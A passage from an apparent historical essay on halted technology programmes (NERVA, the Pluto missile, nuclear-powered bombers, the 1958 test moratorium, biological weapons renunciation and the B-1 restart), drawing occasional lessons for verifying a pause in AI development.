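The nuclear rocket survived these reviews partly because Senator Clinton Anderson of New Mexico, a close friend of President Johnson, strongly supported it. Under Anderson's influence, Johnson approved a large engine, NERVA II, in February 1967. Congress resisted because members thought the engine would commit them to a $200 billion Mars expedition, and it settled for a smaller engine with 75,000 pounds of thrust. The members who objected were right to count much more than the cost of finishing the engine, since it would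 be worth little without a spacecraft and somewhere to go.

The Mars plan returned briefly in 1969, with the mission scheduled for 1981, but President Nixon had little interest in expensive human spaceflight. In January 1970 NASA permanently ended production of the Saturn V, the giant Moon rocket that was to carry the nuclear stage into orbit. *The Last Days of the Nuclear Shuttle (1971)* (Portree, 2016) recounts that NASA planners were asking contractors that month to design a fleet of 15 nuclear ships for 157 trips between the Earth and the Moon. The contractors began to study launching the nuclear ship in pieces aboard the proposed space shuttle.

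In February 1971 Anderson held a hearing on the administration's plan to cut NERVA's funding from $110 million to $30 million. NASA's acting head told him that "NERVA needs the Shuttle, but the Shuttle does not need NERVA." The next budget request included no money for the engine. By then Anderson was too ill to defend it well, and more than 30 other members of Congress tried and failed to change the administration's mind. The last tests were in the summer of 1972, and all work on the rocket ended in January 1973.

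Ballistic missiles made Pluto unnecessary, while NERVA mainly lost the mission that justified it. Koenig reports that chemical rockets also replaced NERVA in its last proposed use, moving cargo between orbits, because analysts found they could do it more cheaply. Only the long flight to Mars made full use of the nuclear engine's efficiency, and the government had decided not to go. The loss of a mission is a less secure reason for a halt than a substitute, because a later government could decide to go after all. Pluto could regain its purpose only if ballistic missiles stopped being good enough.

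Anderson's support explains Rover's longer life better than sunk cost does. The programme had spent far more by 1971 than it had in earlier years, yet it became easier to cancel once he could no longer fight for it.

### Did danger matter on its own?

Safety concerns might have stopped both machines even if a customer had wanted them. Pluto would have taken off from American territory and flown low over allied countries with an almost unshielded reactor. The expected noise on the ground was about 150 decibels, and its designers calculated that the shock wave alone might kill people. It was also unclear where to test it. Jim Hadley, a Livermore physicist, asked Herken how the laboratory could have convinced people that a runaway missile would not "run at low level through Las Vegas." One proposal was to fly it on a long tether in Nevada. A more realistic one was to fly it in figures of eight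 near Wake Island in the Pacific and then sink it in 20,000 feet of water.

Herken believes the problem of flight testing finally ended Pluto. Hadley's recollection supports him, but Herken published it 26 years after the event. The 1964 article mentions no such objection. It reports that the Defense Department was studying plans for flight tests, and that the radioactive particles would spread too thinly to harm anyone below. The magazine favoured the project and may have played down the danger, and officials may have discussed it privately. Still, the United States had exploded nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as recently as 1962, so its government could tolerate fallout when it wanted a weapon badly enough.

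The danger probably contributed to the cancellation by making the missile less useful, since it might injure allies, and more expensive, since testing in the middle of the Pacific cost more than testing at home. With ballistic missiles already available, the Defense Department had little reason to accept either disadvantage. The surviving accounts don't show what it would have done without ballistic missiles. Hadley said that every few years an Air Force officer discovered Pluto and telephoned the laboratory, then lost interest on hearing about the radiation and the flight tests. This suggests the danger helped prevent the project's revival, whatever part it had played in 1964.

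There is less sign that safety concerns ended the rocket programme. In February 1971 D. J. Osias, an analyst working for NASA, warned that astronauts would receive 10 rem of radiation each time the engine ran. Osias assumed a yearly limit of 10 to 25 rem, which one or two firings would have used up. An explosion in low orbit could also have dropped large radioactive pieces on the Earth. These were serious objections, but the administration was already planning to cut NERVA's budget that month, and NASA's stated reason was that the shuttle had priority. Concern about accidents was also not new. In January 1965 Los Alamos deliberately destroyed a reactor in Nevada to learn how one would behave in an accident, and the programme continued for another eight years.

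## Rivals that stopped together: American and Soviet nuclear-powered aircraft

Three years before Pluto's cancellation, ballistic missiles had already left the nuclear-powered bomber, a larger project, without a customer. The bomber's supporters had an extra argument for finishing it, warning that the Soviet Union was building one too and might fly it first.

A false belief about a competitor can sustain a rivalry. In 1958 US Air Force intelligence thought that a Soviet nuclear engine might already be flying, but Soviet engineers had not yet put a reactor in the air, which the Americans had done in 1955. The false belief helped keep the American programme going for about three years after senior officials first tried to cancel it. In 1961 both countries stopped, without an agreement or any arrangement for checking on each other.

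### Why the shield defeats the aircraft

The Air Force wanted a bomber that could patrol for days or weeks without refuelling, out of reach of a surprise attack on its base. A reactor seemed to offer this endurance, as it did for Pluto. An early MIT study found that nuclear flight was possible but warned that newer technology would probably make such aircraft obsolete, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The World Wasn’t Ready for Nuclear-Powered Bombers*.

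Two companies worked on engines. General Electric's design passed air straight through the reactor, as Pluto's did, but added a compressor in front and a turbine behind. It was fairly simple but left a trail of radioactive exhaust. Pratt & Whitney's design used liquid metal to carry heat from the reactor to radiators inside a jet engine. This allowed a smaller, lighter reactor, but the plumbing was complicated and nobody had yet used the chosen coolant in a reactor, as GAO's *Review of Manned Aircraft Nuclear Propulsion Program* (1963), an audit for Congress, explains.

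Both designs needed a heavy radiation shield. A running reactor gives off neutrons and gamma rays that would kill an unprotected crew, and only a mass of material can stop them. Lead and other dense metals work best against gamma rays, while water, rubber and paraffin slow down neutrons. In a submarine the sea supports the weight of the shield, but an aircraft's wings have to lift it. A heavier aircraft needs more thrust and therefore a more powerful reactor, which gives off more radiation and so needs a heavier shield. The shield also weighs as much on landing as at take-off, whereas an ordinary bomber gets lighter as it burns fuel.

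Designers tried to save weight by putting part of the shield around the reactor and the rest around the crew. That left the rest of the aircraft exposed, so contractors had to test how well tyres, oils and electronics withstood radiation. Soviet studies of one bomber suggested that nobody could go near it for two or three months after a flight, according to *Fakes that pay off*, an article from Ingenium, Canada's national science museums. Some American enthusiasts proposed using older airmen because they would probably die of other causes before the radiation killed them.

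In 1959 the scientists who advised the AEC thought General Electric's engine could power an experimental aircraft in flight. It was much less clear that anyone could build a nuclear-powered bomber that was safe for its crew and better than an ordinary one.

### Reactors carried as cargo

In 1955 the Air Force put a working reactor in the rear bomb bay of a B-36, a huge bomber with six propeller engines and four jets. The reactor weighed 35,000 pounds. Engineers added a new crew section that was lined with lead and rubber and weighed nearly 12 tons, and they installed a water barrier behind it. By March 1957 the modified bomber, the NB-36H, had made 47 flights. The reactor ran for 89 hours in all, and only at cruising altitude. A second aircraft measured the radiation, and a third carried parachutists who could seal off the site if the bomber crashed.

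The reactor did not propel the NB-36H or power any of its systems. Its output was one megawatt according to Smithsonian magazine and three according to Garthoff (2016), who worked for the CIA during these years and later wrote a history of the contest. A later General Electric test reactor, designed for up to 35 megawatts, could potentially have run two jet engines. The NB-36H's reactor had less than a tenth of that output, but the plane still needed tons of shielding to protect its crew.

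The Soviet Union took up the idea later. The physicist Anatoly Alexandrov suggested it in 1952, but the government thought it would take too long and cost too much. In August 1955 it changed its mind and ordered the aircraft design bureaus led by Vladimir Myasishchev and Andrei Tupolev to begin work.

That December, Soviet officials learned about the NB-36H. Garthoff, relying on a 1993 Russian account, writes that Soviet intelligence judged a flight late that month to be a successful shielding test, and that the Soviets saw it as a step towards a nuclear-powered bomber. This was reasonable, because the US Air Force did have a bomber project at the time, but the flight had not shown that a reactor could propel an aircraft. The news spurred the Soviet scientists, and in March 1956 the government ordered Tupolev to build a flying laboratory like the American one.

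Tupolev's engineers modified a Tu-95, the largest Soviet bomber, to carry a reactor, and it made 34 flights between May and August 1961, many of them with the reactor shut down. Its ordinary engines provided all the thrust, as the NB-36H's had. *Pokusy s jaderným reaktorem na palubě*, an aviation history reposted on the Czech environmental site Enviweb, calls the results promising because little radiation reached the cabin. Garthoff writes that the flights quickly showed that the shielding problem was too great. Both could be right, because a reactor that could drive the aircraft would have needed a much heavier shield than the one that worked for the test reactor.

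### A Soviet lead that did not exist

American intelligence agencies prepare joint assessments called national intelligence estimates. In November 1957, a month after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, an estimate mentioned Soviet nuclear aircraft for the first time. The analysts had "no positive evidence" of research on such an aircraft but thought that Soviet engineers were probably developing parts for its reactor.

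Eleven more estimates covered the subject by the end of 1961. By Garthoff's count, Air Force intelligence dissented in eight of them, each time suggesting that the Soviet Union might be further ahead. The table compares some of these judgements with what Soviet engineers were doing.

| Date | Joint estimate | Air Force dissent | Soviet work at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1958 | An early test flight is possible | A nuclear engine may be flying now | Reactor about to start ground tests |
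| December 1958 | A test aircraft could fly within a few years | A nuclear engine may be flying now | Reactor still on the ground |
| February 1960 | No nuclear bombers in service by mid-1964 | A few may be in service by then | Reactor still on the ground |
| August 1961 | No useful aircraft by 1966 | None | Flying laboratory finishing its tests |
| October 1963 | No mention | A bomber may appear in about 1968 | Designs on paper only |

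The agencies had almost no information about the Soviet program. AEC chairman John McCone told Congress in 1959 that any date for a Soviet nuclear-powered flight was "purely a matter of conjecture."

The public heard a much more confident version. In its 1 December issue, the trade magazine Aviation Week (1958) published a story headlined "Soviets Flight Testing Nuclear Bomber." The story included dimensions and sketches of the aircraft and claimed that a wide variety of foreign observers had seen it over Moscow. An editorial in the same issue complained that American engineers working on nuclear flight had suffered "financial starvation, scientific scoffing and top-level indifference."

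The aircraft was Myasishchev's M-50, which American intelligence had spotted on a Moscow airfield that August and code-named Bounder. It had ordinary engines and did not fly until October 1959. Someone had evidently leaked secret material to the magazine, but nobody has publicly identified the source. Ingenium points out that the magazine's drawings closely resemble views of the Bounder in a briefing that General Electric, one of the two engine contractors, had prepared in early November. The story appeared four days after the end of a budget review in which the Defense Department refused money for flight tests. Garthoff concludes that most of it was invented to win support for the American programme.

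The story seemed to work at first. According to *Atom-Powered Bomber*, a news agency report in Papers Past, some Defense Department officials thought there might be some truth in it, and Senator Dennis Chavez, who chaired the subcommittee on military spending, promised President Eisenhower all the money he wanted for a nuclear aircraft. But on 10 December Eisenhower told reporters there was "absolutely no intelligence" to support the claim, and CIA director Allen Dulles reportedly did not believe it either. The magazine's editor later argued that whether the aircraft had flown on nuclear power was "not really the point," because the United States was falling behind anyway.

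Those most convinced of a Soviet lead were often those who wanted an American aircraft. The Air Force and the AEC, which paid for nearly all the American work, were also the most consistent alarmists on the committee that assessed Soviet nuclear progress. Garthoff finds that the estimates followed the American programme's progress and setbacks more closely than the little that was known about the Soviet one. Analysts were reluctant to play down the competition while it was part of the case for the American aircraft. They may have been sincere, but their alarm was poor evidence of Soviet progress. Claims about Chinese AI from companies that want support for their own work call for similar caution.

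The Soviet Union did have a programme, and its officials reasoned in much the same way. In November 1959 Vasily Yemelyanov, the head of its civilian atomic energy agency, told American reporters that his country would have been proud to announce a nuclear flight if it had made one. Garthoff, his interpreter, asked him privately whether the work was going on. Yemelyanov said it was and that "it would be foolish not to," although he did not know how far the military had got.

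### From a blocked cancellation to a real one

In October 1957, members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy urged Eisenhower to speed up the nuclear aircraft, citing the Soviet Union's recent launch of Sputnik. In December, the Air Force proposed putting a nuclear engine into an existing type of aircraft. Eisenhower refused in February 1958, arguing that an early demonstration would draw effort away from a militarily useful bomber.

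In 1958 the National Security Council, the president's main forum for defence policy, also made an initial decision to cancel the whole programme, but the Air Force, the AEC and the Joint Committee blocked it. Garthoff places this during the alarm that followed Sputnik, so the *Aviation Week* story is not needed to explain the reprieve. Besides fear of the Soviet Union, the programme had the protection of the Joint Committee, which had followed it for a decade, and of large contractors with an interest in it. But the appeals to Eisenhower show that its supporters considered Soviet progress one of their best arguments.

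The argument kept the programme going but did not get an aircraft built. By February 1959 the Joint Committee was complaining that the government spent $150 million a year on "a holding operation" to avoid making difficult decisions. GAO later counted eight phases between 1952 and 1961, with goals ranging from applied research to a complete weapon. The AEC had nearly finished an $8 million building in Idaho for testing the engine and the aircraft when the Defense Department dropped its flight plans in July 1959, and three years later the building had been useful only for storage.

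Herbert York, then the department's research director, argued against early flight that month. He wrote that the programme had spent most of its $900 million looking for short cuts and was still at least four years from a reactor and engine that "can just barely fly." Smithsonian magazine attributes this assessment to GAO, but the auditors were quoting York. He did not expect a nuclear aircraft that the military could depend on before about 1970.

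Eisenhower had agreed to sharp cuts in June 1959. In December the Defense Department told the Navy to end its separate work on an engine for a nuclear flying boat. There was nowhere to test a nuclear aircraft, because the AEC would not allow flights from its Idaho site and a safety panel wanted them kept over the ocean. In 1960 the Air Force put a radiation laboratory in Georgia on standby, and the administration decided to leave the programme's future to the next president. In its last budget, in January 1961, the administration halved the effort and funded only one of the two engines, without choosing which.

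Kennedy (1961), in *Special Message to the Congress on the Defense Budget*, ended work on both engines and the airframe on 28 March. He wrote that the country had spent about $1 billion over nearly 15 years, would need at least another billion just for a first experimental flight, and was still "very remote" from a useful aircraft. Missiles were already arriving as a substitute. The same message raised the planned number of Polaris missile submarines from 19 to 29 and doubled the production capacity for Minuteman, a new land-based missile.

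Time's *Grounded by the Budget* reported that several manufacturers protested. General Electric disputed both Kennedy's cost estimate and his claim that useful nuclear flight was remote, according to L.A. Daily Mirror's *Kennedy Kills Project to Build Atomic Airplane* (2011). The company had some evidence, having recently started two jet engines on nuclear heat alone, and it told engineers early in 1961 that it could have an engine ready when someone built an aircraft for it. But those engines had run on a large test stand on the ground, where they did not have to lift a radiation shield. The people closest to the work believed they had a route to flight, so this was a halt rather than a technical failure. Kennedy doubted whether the aircraft would be useful once it flew. More than 7,000 contractor employees were working on the programme when it ended.

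Some accounts make the programme look seven times as expensive as Kennedy said it was because they don't mention that their figures are adjusted for inflation. Garthoff puts the cost at about $7 billion, and Brookings' *Converted B-36 bomber (NB-36H)* puts it at "more than $7 billion." Both figures go back to a study that the Brookings Institution completed in 1998, and its summary of that study lists the programme at $7.0 billion in constant 1996 dollars. In the dollars of the time, GAO put the total at $1,040 million, almost all of it paid by the Air Force and the AEC in nearly equal shares.

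### A secret ending and a proposed deception

Missiles were also displacing bombers in the Soviet Union. In December 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, created a separate missile force and cut back the role of strategic bombers. By then Myasishchev's bureau had largely abandoned one nuclear bomber, the M-60. It then mostly dropped a second, the M-30, when the government told it to help develop a long-range missile. Tupolev's flying laboratory was the main project left, and the leadership cancelled the programme after its test flights in the summer of 1961. Garthoff attributes the decision to the weight of the shield and growing doubts that the aircraft would be worth its cost, much the same reasons as in the United States. That explanation is partly inference, because the Soviet government never announced or explained the decision.

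Published dates for the end of the Soviet effort differ because they refer to different events. Garthoff gives 1961, the year of the decision that followed the flying laboratory's tests. Enviweb gives August 1966 for the end of Aircraft 119, a later stage in which nuclear heat would have driven two of a Tu-95's four engines. Tupolev's bureau never built it, and tight budgets and newer conventional aircraft ended the project. Some accounts give 1969, but neither Garthoff nor Enviweb links that year to a decision to stop.

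American intelligence took two years to notice the Soviet halt. In August 1961 analysts suspected that the programme had run into "serious obstacles," and in July 1963 they wrote that the Soviet Union might have cut it back or cancelled it. In October 1963 the Air Force still disagreed. Its objection was logical, since a lack of evidence could mean either that the work had stopped or that the Soviet Union was hiding it well.

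Some Soviet officials wanted to exploit that uncertainty. In November 1961 the defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, and an intelligence general, Pyotr Ivashutin, proposed to "promote a legend" that the Soviet Union had successfully tested an aircraft with a nuclear engine. They planned to describe it as a version of the M-50, which *Aviation Week* had mistaken for a nuclear-powered bomber. The M-50 had made its last flight that July, at an air show in front of Western observers. Garthoff does not know whether the leadership approved the plan and has found no sign that anyone carried it out. Still, the proposal suggests that senior Soviet officers thought a false report might influence American decisions, and the *Aviation Week* affair gave them some grounds for thinking so.

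Both countries later returned to the idea on a smaller scale. The US Navy paid Lockheed to study a nuclear version of the C-5A, a huge transport aircraft. *Airbreathing Nuclear Propulsion*, a later NASA paper by Rom, mentions continuing research on light reactors for aircraft. A Soviet An-22 transport carried a small reactor on flights from 1972. None of this led to an aircraft that flew on nuclear power.

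### Why both stopped

The order of events does not suggest that either country was waiting for the other. Kennedy cancelled the American programme in March 1961, when his intelligence agencies still believed that the Soviet Union had one. Nixon would later give up biological weapons in much the same way, without knowing what Soviet scientists were doing. Tupolev's flying laboratory first flew about two months after Kennedy publicly announced the cancellation. The announcement may have made it easier for Soviet leaders to stop that summer, but Garthoff does not list it among their reasons.

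The two halts coincided because engineers in both countries ran into the same obstacle and both governments had the same substitute. Neither government needed to verify that the other had stopped, because being wrong would have done it little harm. A Soviet nuclear bomber would have been heavy and hard to maintain, and it would not have stopped American missiles. The Defense Department had largely accepted this by December 1958. Time reported that the department was ready to endure the propaganda if the Soviet Union flew a nuclear aircraft first, even nonstop around the world.

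That reasoning applied to the aircraft but not to the wider arms race, which continued with the missiles that replaced them. Both countries also kept developing nuclear-powered submarines, which could carry the weight of a reactor's shield and stay hidden underwater longer than any other vessel.

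## Halting while a rival may continue: nuclear tests and biological weapons

The United States could give up the nuclear-powered bomber without knowing whether the Soviet Union had done the same, because a Soviet one would have been little threat. Stopping work is harder when a rival could benefit from continuing it in secret. A government in that position has to inspect the rival, trust it, or decide that it would be safe enough even if the rival deceived it.

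American leaders halted nuclear tests in 1958 and renounced biological weapons in 1969, both times without any means of inspecting the Soviet Union. The test moratorium lasted less than three years. The renunciation of biological weapons is still in force after 57 years, although for about twenty of them the Soviet Union ran what the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* describes as by far the largest such programme any nation has undertaken.

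### A moratorium without a treaty

Engineers need test explosions to find out whether a new warhead works, so a halt in testing slows an arms race without removing any weapons. By the mid-1950s people around the world also feared radioactive fallout from the tests. In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced a halt to its tests, which put the United States under pressure to follow, as Burr and Montford (2003) recount in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*. That summer Soviet and Western scientists met in Geneva to work out whether anyone could detect violations of a test ban. They concluded that a network of 170 monitoring posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton (equal to 1,000 tons of TNT) and 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. They did not settle who would staff the posts or how to decide when an inspection was necessary.

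On 22 August 1958, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year from the start of treaty negotiations, unless the Soviet Union resumed its own tests (Eisenhower, 1958, *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*). He would then renew the suspension year by year as part of a treaty, but only if an inspection system was working and the two sides were making progress on wider arms control. Khrushchev agreed to begin talks on 31 October but not to a moratorium, according to the foreword to *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Ogle, 1985), an official history.

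All three nuclear powers carried out last-minute tests before the talks began, and the Soviet Union continued testing until 3 November. Four days later, about a week after the moratorium began, Eisenhower declared that the continued Soviet tests relieved the United States "from any obligation," though it would refrain from testing for the time being (*Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, 1958).

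In 1959 the United States and Britain extended their suspension of tests to the end of the year, and the Soviet Union promised not to test until another country did, Time reported. Secretary of State Christian Herter privately suggested that American officials treat the moratorium as continuing from week to week, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Meeting*. On 29 December Eisenhower (1959), in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, announced that from January 1960 the United States would be "free to resume" testing and promised only to give notice first.

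France had not joined the moratorium. It exploded its first bomb in the Sahara in February 1960 and three more by April 1961. The Soviet promise, read literally, lapsed with the first French test, but the Soviet Union waited another eighteen months before testing again. French testing gave it an excuse to resume but was probably not the main reason.

### The argument over inspection

Eisenhower had wanted negotiators to use the moratorium to agree on inspections, but they never did. Distant instruments could detect explosions in the air, but an underground explosion could look like an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviet Union at first demanded an effective veto over each visit. In late 1959 the Americans and the British presented new data suggesting that the Geneva scientists had underestimated how hard it was to identify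 underground tests. The data, which later turned out to be wrong, made the talks more difficult.

By the spring of 1960 the two sides were close to a treaty that would have left small underground tests to a separate moratorium. The Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane on 1 May, ending the chance of settling the remaining issues at that month's summit.

Under Kennedy, the dispute came down to the number of inspections. The United States first asked for 20 a year, and Kennedy was eventually willing to consider five or six, while the Soviet Union offered two or three. Neither side saw inspection purely as a check on testing. Eisenhower had hoped it would open Soviet society to outside observers. Khrushchev did not want them there, and wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position." A government that is behind can have as much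 reason to keep inspectors out as one that is cheating, which could also make an AI halt hard to verify.

### Who was ready to resume

While the moratorium was still in effect, the Soviet Union prepared to resume testing. American intelligence agencies judged that work at the test sites had been under way for many months as a contingency, and that Soviet leaders probably decided in late July 1961 to resume. According to the Office of the Historian's *Brief of Special National Intelligence Estimate* (1961), the agencies believed that the Soviet military wanted to test new designs, most urgently for missile defence, and that a confrontation with the West over Berlin gave Khrushchev a reason to display strength. At a Kremlin meeting that July, the weapons designer Andrei Sakharov objected that new tests would yield little technically and would damage international security. He was the only person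 to object openly, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*.

On 1 September the Soviet Union began a series of 45 nuclear explosions in 65 days, by the count in Ogle's history. One was the largest ever, with published yield estimates ranging from 50 to 63 megatons.

The United States had nothing comparable ready. After 1958 it had dismantled most of its testing infrastructure in Nevada and the Pacific. The Nevada site had no budget for test readiness between June 1960 and early 1961, because the available money went to research on detecting underground explosions. The White House asked the AEC for a standby plan on 8 August 1961, according to a list of documents in the Office of the Historian's *August 1961*. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Operations Nougat and Whetstone* records that staff in Nevada received orders to prepare on 1 September,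 Kennedy authorised underground tests on the 5th, and they began on the 15th. Atmospheric tests required a military task force and a base on Christmas Island in the Pacific, so they did not start until late April 1962, more than five months after the Soviet series had ended.

Secret preparation allowed the Soviet Union to go from an announcement to a full test series within days, which left no time for diplomacy. The lack of American preparation made moving first more rewarding. Keeping test teams on standby during any future moratorium would have addressed this, but Kennedy rejected the idea in the address published as the White House's *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962). He said his administration had studied it and found it impossible, because a free society could not keep its best scientists working on an experiment that might never take place. Standby teams would also have given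 each side more reason to fear that the other was about to resume testing, if both were visibly ready to do so.

Kennedy conceded that the Soviet tests alone had not given the Soviet Union nuclear superiority. He worried more that Soviet designers would use the results to plan another series while the United States refrained from testing. The gains from each series would build on the last, so the United States could not safely ignore even one round of cheating. He promised never to offer another "uninspected moratorium."

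The Limited Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 avoided the dispute over inspectors. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union could agree only on a ban that each side could largely check from outside the other's territory, so they banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, and allowed them underground. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, accepted the treaty on condition that the United States improved its own monitoring and kept up its weapons work, and the AEC ran a programme to stay ready for atmospheric tests. The treaty ended atmospheric testing by the superpowers, although France and China continued. It also made underground tests routine, so the arms race went on.

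### Nixon gives up biological weapons

Biological weapons spread living organisms, such as anthrax bacteria, to make people, animals or crops ill. Nixon ended the American programme on 25 November 1969, when it had just reached fruition after 25 years, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*. His decision followed a review he had ordered soon after taking office, the first of chemical and biological weapons policy in more than fifteen years.

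Officials had to judge what biological weapons added to the nuclear arsenal. Germs take days to make people ill and depend on the wind, so commanders could not count on them in battle, and the United States could already threaten nuclear retaliation against anyone who used them first. Critics also warned that by perfecting a cheap weapon of mass destruction, the United States was showing poorer countries how to acquire it. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep some offensive capability, but Nixon did not think it worth having. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) quotes the American verdict that "BW lacked military usefulness." In public, Nixon put more emphasis on the weapons' unpredictable effects.

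Eisenhower had made his offer to suspend nuclear tests conditional on Soviet restraint, but Nixon renounced biological weapons without asking for anything in return. The United States kept its defensive research, extended the renunciation to toxins in February 1970 and destroyed its stocks over the next two years, with American and foreign journalists watching.

Britain had meanwhile proposed a treaty against biological weapons. The Soviet Union opposed it until 1971, then helped the United States draft the final text of the Biological Weapons Convention, signed in April 1972. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg 2014) says the two superpowers removed on-site verification from the British draft, though other historians say the draft never included it. The final treaty had no inspections. The United States could accept this more easily because it had already decided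 to give up the weapons, whatever the Soviet Union did.

### The Soviet expansion

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since 1928. At the end of 1971, a few months before it signed the convention, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the programme. By Leitenberg's account, the programme eventually had 40 to 50 facilities and a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. The factories could have begun making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of being ordered to. Part of the work took place in Biopreparat, a new, nominally civilian organisation.

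Zilinskas attributes the expansion mainly to two men. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading biochemist, feared that Soviet biology would fall further behind after decades in which the state had suppressed genetics, and he saw the military as the quickest source of money. Colleagues recalled him saying that the party would never pay for ten new medicines, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support." The quotation may be apocryphal, but most of the former weapons scientists Zilinskas and Leitenberg interviewed agreed that he was the programme's most influential promoter.

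Yefim Smirnov was the general in charge of Soviet biological weapons. Some of his colleagues in the defence ministry thought the weapons unnecessary because the Soviet Union now had a growing nuclear arsenal. The same argument had prevailed in Washington, and Zilinskas suggests that Nixon's decision to end the American programme may have strengthened it in Moscow. Smirnov probably answered that the Americans had lied and moved their programme into companies and universities. The documents are still secret, so this account relies heavily on inference.

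Soviet security officers told the scientists in the programme much the same story about the Americans. In August 1972 a Soviet delegation visited former American weapons facilities that were becoming cancer research laboratories, and its leader complained that the tour was superficial. The United States had shown more than the convention required, but a tour could not rule out that the work had moved elsewhere.

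From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed false information about weapons research to Soviet intelligence. After November 1969 they used a double agent to claim that a secret offensive programme was continuing. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of the deception only in early 1971, and it stopped by the middle of that year. In a 2012 history, Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote that it may have led the Soviet Union to expand its work on anthrax (described in *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare*, Bangor Daily News, 2012). Two years later Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former officials that the deception had not affected the Soviet decision to violate the convention. Both judgements could be right, since the false reports might have increased production of one weapon without causing the whole programme.

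### How the secret came out

Western governments had reason to suspect a Soviet biological weapons programme long before they had proof. In 1979 anthrax killed more than 60 people near a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, and the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a major Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and described the programme. Leitenberg dates his defection to October and Zilinskas to March.

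The United States and Britain protested privately in March 1990. Over the next year and a half, their leaders and officials raised the matter with Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister up to fifteen times. Gorbachev denied that the programme existed, although party records show that he knew about it. In 1992, under American pressure, the new Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted it and promised to end it. Russia agreed that September to allow visits to its military biological facilities, but talks on the arrangements had collapsed by 1996. Western aid programmes did gain access to the Biopreparat sites and helped convert them to civilian work. Three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014, so nobody abroad could tell whether the offensive work had ended.

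### Why the American halt held

The American renunciation of biological weapons lasted partly because, for most of two decades, American leaders did not know for certain that the Soviet Union was cheating. They knew by 1990, and responded with protests, inspections and aid rather than new weapons. This did test the renunciation, but only mildly, because the Soviet Union was collapsing at the time.

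The better explanation is that Soviet cheating gave the United States little reason to resume. Leitenberg reports that Soviet delivery systems could not reach the American mainland outside Alaska, and that he found no evidence of a biological warhead for intercontinental missiles. American nuclear weapons still deterred an attack, and an American stock of anthrax would not have protected anyone from Soviet anthrax. By contrast, the United States stopped producing chemical weapons in 1969 but did not renounce them, and in 1987 it resumed production, citing Soviet stocks. Generals could imagine using nerve gas on a European battlefield but had much less use for biological weapons.

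Detection alone therefore does not explain why the nuclear test halt collapsed and the biological weapons halt held. In 1961 the United States learned of the Soviet breach immediately and resumed testing within about two weeks. It had no proof of the Soviet biological weapons programme for about eighteen years, and even once it had proof, it did not restart its own. Verification matters most when a rival could gain a lead by cheating and the other side would need the same technology to catch up.

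Supporters of unilateral restraint can fairly say that Nixon gave up weapons his country did not need, and that the Soviet programme had its own causes. An open American programme would have given Smirnov a stronger case. The convention also made the Soviet work illegal, which gave Western governments firmer grounds to demand that it stop. Those who think the Soviet Union exploited American restraint can point to about twenty years in which it was largely alone in developing biological weapons, protected by a treaty it was breaking. People in Western Europe and China, who were within range of those weapons, bore more of the risk than Americans.

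Nixon's decision looks like a success because it ended the American programme, as intended. The convention was meant to end every country's programme, but for its first two decades it failed with the Soviet Union, the country that mattered most. Inspections might have exposed the Soviet programme sooner. But the Soviet government would allow only two or three visits a year to check for nuclear tests, so it was unlikely to open dozens of secret laboratories, and insisting on inspections in 1972 might well have meant no convention.

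## What a halt leaves behind, and how projects are restarted

Resuming a halted project takes money, time and skill. The United States was slow to resume atmospheric nuclear tests after the moratorium collapsed in 1961, partly because it had dismantled most of its testing infrastructure.

The formula applied to Pluto weighed the machine's value beyond what a substitute provides (V − S) against the cost remaining at the halt (R), and a restart needs only one more term. While the project lies idle some of its achievements decay, and anyone who wants to resume must also pay to replace those losses, L. A restart makes sense if

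V − S > R + L

As a halt continues, designs and test data go missing, trained people retire or find other work, test sites close, and suppliers stop making specialised parts. To restart, a project also needs a sponsor who still wants the result, and an office or lobby that has broken up takes time to rebuild. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) similarly divides a nuclear weapons complex into materials, competencies, meanings and institutions. "Meanings" include what people think the weapons are for, and a sponsor's interest depends on that.

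A halted project can therefore be restarted because it lost little. It can also be restarted after heavy losses if the machine becomes more valuable or its substitute begins to look worse.

### The B-1 bomber

President Carter cancelled production of the B-1 bomber on 30 June 1977. The Air Force had planned to buy 244 of the aircraft, at about $100 million each, to fly fast and low under Soviet radar. Carter thought the old B-52s could do the job for less by launching cruise missiles from a safe distance. But he let the test programme continue, saying it would preserve a technical base in case the alternatives ran into difficulty.

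Three prototypes were already flying, and the manufacturer, Rockwell, completed a fourth, which first flew in February 1979. Tests continued until April 1981, so pilots and engineers stayed in practice and the Air Force, which never stopped wanting a new bomber, kept collecting data. General Electric, which made the engines, adapted their design for fighter aircraft.

Ronald Reagan attacked the B-1's cancellation in his 1980 election campaign, and in October 1981, as president, he ordered 100 of a revised version, the B-1B. The first B-1B flew three years later, whereas the original B-1 had taken four and a half years to get from contract to first flight. The B-1B entered service in 1986.

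The reversal was cheap only in the sense that L was small. The government expected to pay $20.5 billion for the 100 aircraft, but most of that was the cost of building them, which Carter had refused to pay. He had kept the tests going in case the cruise missile failed. The missile worked, but his successor still drew on those tests to restart the program. Boeing's supersonic airliner, by contrast, had no flying prototype and soon lost much of its workforce.

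### Nuclear rockets after 1973

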